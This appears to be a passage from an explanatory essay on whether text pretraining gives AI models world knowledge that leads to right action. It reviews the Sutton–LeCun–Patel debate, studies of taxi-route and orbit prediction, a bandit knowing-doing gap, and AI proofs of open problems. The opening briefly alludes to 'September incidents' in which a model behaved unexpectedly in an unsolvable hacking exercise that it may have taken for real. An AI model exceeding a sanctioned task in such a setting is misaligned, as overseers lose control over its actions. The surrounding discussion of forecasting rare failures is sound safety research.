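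The September incidents are an example of such a gap. Before them, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic could not have reliably predicted what Mythos 5 would do in such an exercise by extrapolating from scores on its existing tests.

Larger pretrained models have the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts that had been marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A hundredfold increase in size was not enough to remove the error, but even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so forecasts could still be better for the biggest models.

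Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, use the test group's risk scores to forecast the deployment group's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. The error could also shrink because the model became more dangerous, so they allow only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

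In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that simply lowered the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simple simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into rare traps, the new method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher score.

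Neither experiment resembles an agent working alone for 30 hours. Each test input for such an agent would be a whole run, so even a small test would be expensive. The large training set must also contain some of the rare inputs. Otherwise, nobody could tell from the forecast error that anything is missing.

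## The dispute over whether knowledge of the world leads to right action

Some driving models describe a hazard but keep driving. This fits a broader criticism from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who argue that predicting text doesn't teach a model the consequences of acting. Others reply that a model can't predict text well without learning how the world works, and that further training can teach it to act on this knowledge.

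### Sutton and LeCun's objections

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models "don't have the ability to predict what will happen," which he considers essential to a world model. In his view, they learn only how people tend to respond.

Sutton's argument depends on feedback. Reinforcement learning lets an agent check what it has learned against the results of its own actions. In pretraining, a language model sees only what somebody wrote in a given situation. He argues that nothing in this setup defines the right thing to say, so what the model learns can't count as prior knowledge of what is right. If something surprising happens when people use the model, its weights don't change.

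Sutton's argument seems too sweeping. Pretraining text includes accident reports, laboratory notes and error logs, and predicting the next line of an error log means predicting what a computer did. But during pretraining the model never chooses the actions it reads about, and people write about only some of the things they try. Post-training can provide the feedback Sutton wants, so his argument applies mainly to pretraining.

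In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, no training set can be broad enough to cover every rare situation.

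LeCun is more concerned with the physical world. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. At a Paris conference later that year, he said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). His evidence, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is that there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

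The description "completely useless" is hard to reconcile with *VLM4VLA*, where pretraining on images and text greatly improved robot control in simulation. The lack of household robots is weak evidence about language models, since hardware, cost and a shortage of robot data could all be responsible. Like Sutton, LeCun has a commercial interest in the outcome, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative.

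### The case for starting with text

Patel defended pretraining in the same interview. He argued that imitating trillions of tokens of internet text would seem to require a world model, and that language models have the best world models so far. He agreed that AI systems will need to learn from experience, but thought a pretrained model is a good place to start because it already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward.

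If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from, compared with 0.01% if it succeeds on one in a million. Pretraining can therefore matter a great deal even if the pretrained model usually fails. ReCogDrive, by contrast, produced so few safe plans that reinforcement learning could hardly teach it to brake.

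Patel also compared pretraining to human culture. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so people first imitate their elders and then make adjustments. Sutton accepted this account but called such imitation "a small thing" on top of the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

The two agree more than the interview's combative tone suggests. Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but he said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to methods built on human knowledge and then lose to methods that learn from experience and use more computing power. So the two mainly disagree about whether pretrained language models are a good starting point.

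Defenders of pretraining also don't have to believe that more of it will be enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that a system can improve with experience while its language model stays fixed. Clinicians improved the diagnostic system liteOdyssey this way, by revising its written procedure after reviewing its failures.

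### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn a map by predicting directions. They trained networks from scratch on routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. One learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxi passengers had been picked up and dropped off, and another from random wandering.

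The shortest-route network gave legal directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then overrode some of its turns, much as a closed street forces a driver to detour. When they replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes remained legal. When they replaced 10%, only 6% remained legal. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal turns left 69% of the routes legal.

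A single detour was probably enough to make the network fail. Its training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one, and about a third failed.

The network trained on random wandering was much more robust. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with random ones, 74% of its routes were still legal. This network was larger than the first and learned from about 30 times as many routes. Size doesn't explain its advantage, because another network of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, was at least as fragile as the first. The quantity of data may have played some part, since that other network had about a third as many training routes as the wandering network.

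Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the wandering network's directions. Their map included streets with impossible orientations, so they concluded that this network hadn't learned the true map either.

That conclusion now looks wrong for the wandering network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in its internal state. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from that state with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the state to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose a move that suited the new location.

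The network made mistakes when it lost track of its position on this map. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and in unusual situations the signal for the correct intersection became too weak to stand out. The worst cases came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 left. Such situations made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of one test. Strengthening the correct signal raised success in the detour test from 63% to 72%.

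The two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the same standard of accuracy.

These results count against Sutton's claim that imitation doesn't build a model of the world, because one network learned an accurate map just by predicting turns. But that network trained on wandering routes, which showed where almost every turn led. The other networks, trained on efficient routes like those a good driver would take, got lost after a detour. Human driving data have a similar weakness because they include few emergency stops.

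Random wandering is also closer to the experience Sutton recommends, although the network didn't choose the turns itself. All the networks learned only about Manhattan, so the study is better evidence about varied training data in general than about pretraining on the web.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict something almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

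The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law in order to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples of forces. Instead, its predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all.

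Such formulas probably reflect inaccurate predictions rather than laws the network had learned. But the test was fair in one important respect, because the same software recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities.

A small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network might have lacked the information to calculate the force. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it still didn't recover the law.

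These results show that accurate prediction doesn't force a model to learn the underlying law. Defenders of broad pretraining can reply that this network had only one task, and that a single law becomes more useful when a model must predict many kinds of events. Vafa and colleagues tried to test this on a small scale. They gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten of the forces on it, and the models' predictions of the other forces were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so the result is weak evidence about what those models know of gravity.

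The same study found that pretraining helped even when it didn't produce a full world model. One network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and was then trained to identify which colour had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without pretraining. In a related test, another pretrained network often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the right set of legal moves. It had learned roughly what it needed to predict the next move, and a rare situation may depend on the details it left out.

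### Knowing the rule and choosing otherwise

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between knowing and doing in a simple game. A language model chooses among buttons that give different average rewards, and it has to press them to learn what those rewards are. If it settles too early on a button that seems good, it may never find the best one.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule, which gives each button the score

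average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much to explore. The second term is large for buttons the player has seldom tried, and an untried button takes priority over all the others. The rule is to press the button with the highest score.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but its choices showed another recognition-action gap. In the cases where it identified the right button, it chose the button with the highest score overall only 21% of the time, and the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time. (These two percentages may be shares of all its choices, but either way it chose the familiar button nearly three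 times as often.)

Schmied and colleagues also found that their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of past presses, even if its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this mistake. They suspect that pretraining is partly responsible, since continuing a pattern works well for predicting text but not for choosing a button, but the study has no model without pretraining for comparison.

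Reinforcement learning helped. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried about 40% of them in 50 presses before training and about half afterward. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised this to 70%. Both trained models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, earned more but still explored less well than the standard rule. The researchers measured the gap between knowing and doing in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train, so the evidence that reinforcement learning narrows this gap is indirect.

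Imitation worked even better, and a model trained on 32,000 example runs by a program that followed the rule did about as well as the program. Copying can teach good action if the examples show it, which is more than Sutton's argument would suggest. But somebody has to know the right action first, and in a truly new situation nobody may know it. The Gemma 2 models date from 2024, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in current models.

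### Proofs of long-open problems

The defenders' best evidence comes from mathematics. In 2026, general AI models proved results that experts had pursued for decades. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists several from a few weeks in the autumn, including the Riemann hypothesis and the exact exponent for the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices, which is 9/4.

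Aaronson, a computer scientist, had a personal stake in another of these problems, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It concerns polynomials in many variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. A polynomial's degree, d, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. The conjecture was that if the value varies at all, at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it, however many variables there are. More precisely, flipping that variable changes the value on average by at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the value's variance.

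This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" to a question about its input is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can repeatedly look up the most influential variable until the answer is nearly settled. The conjecture therefore implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

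A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof-checking program Lean verified every step. Four outside experts worked through the proof and explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

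The model can't have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had found one. The literature consisted of partial results, useful techniques and at least one incorrect attempt at a proof, which Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The proof builds on earlier human ideas, but specialists had failed to combine them successfully for well over a decade, so the model must have done more than repeat familiar answers.

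How much of the achievement comes from pretraining is still unclear. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's research system added to the model, and nobody has compared the model with one that lacks broad pretraining. Models also practice mathematics extensively in post-training.

### Why a proof differs from a hazard on the road

A system working on a proof can fail many times and still succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts is right is about 99.3%. The proof checker Lean can reject the plausible but wrong attempts, so they only use up time and computing power. A self-driving car gets one chance to respond to a pedestrian, and may hit them if it follows a plausible but wrong plan.

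However, the checker alone can't explain the proofs. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to search blindly. The model must have been good at choosing which ideas to try, so the proofs are evidence that its abilities extend beyond familiar cases.

A car could also generate several plans and check them before choosing one, but the check would require knowledge of whether the object ahead is solid or the water is too deep, and this is often uncertain. In mathematics, the assumptions are given, and a program can check each step without any other information about the world.

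Sutton drew a similar distinction before any of these proofs appeared. When Patel mentioned AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is more like computation or planning, while "the empirical world has to be learned." The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute his view of physical action, but they weaken his claim that starting with human knowledge always turns out badly, because these systems started with human text and went on to solve problems that people couldn't. He could still be right in the long run if systems that learn only from experience overtake the ones that started with human text.

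### Evidence that would change each side's mind

Sutton and LeCun should give pretraining more credit if it helps models act well in new physical situations after only a little training. Repeating the ReCogDrive braking experiment with and without a pretrained vision-language model would be a good test. Pretraining's defenders would have strong evidence if the pretrained version both stopped for camels and drove through harmless steam, and the other version failed to do both.

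LeCun's own examples, a car that can drive anywhere and a capable household robot, would also count against him if developers built them on language models, but would support his case if developers used the kind of world model he is developing.

Defenders should lose confidence if larger and more broadly pretrained models keep getting better at describing situations but not at acting in them, even after training meant to fix this. They should also reconsider if a system trained without human text learned a wide range of tasks as well as pretrained models do, with similar resources. Sutton expects roughly this second result.

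Researchers could test LeCun's claim about agents more directly by having an agent write down what it expects each action to do before taking it, then comparing these predictions with the results. If the predictions were poor, LeCun would be right that the agent doesn't understand the consequences of its actions. If they were accurate and the agent still acted badly, the problem would be how it chooses actions, as it seems to be with Gemma and the buttons, and a better world model might not help much.
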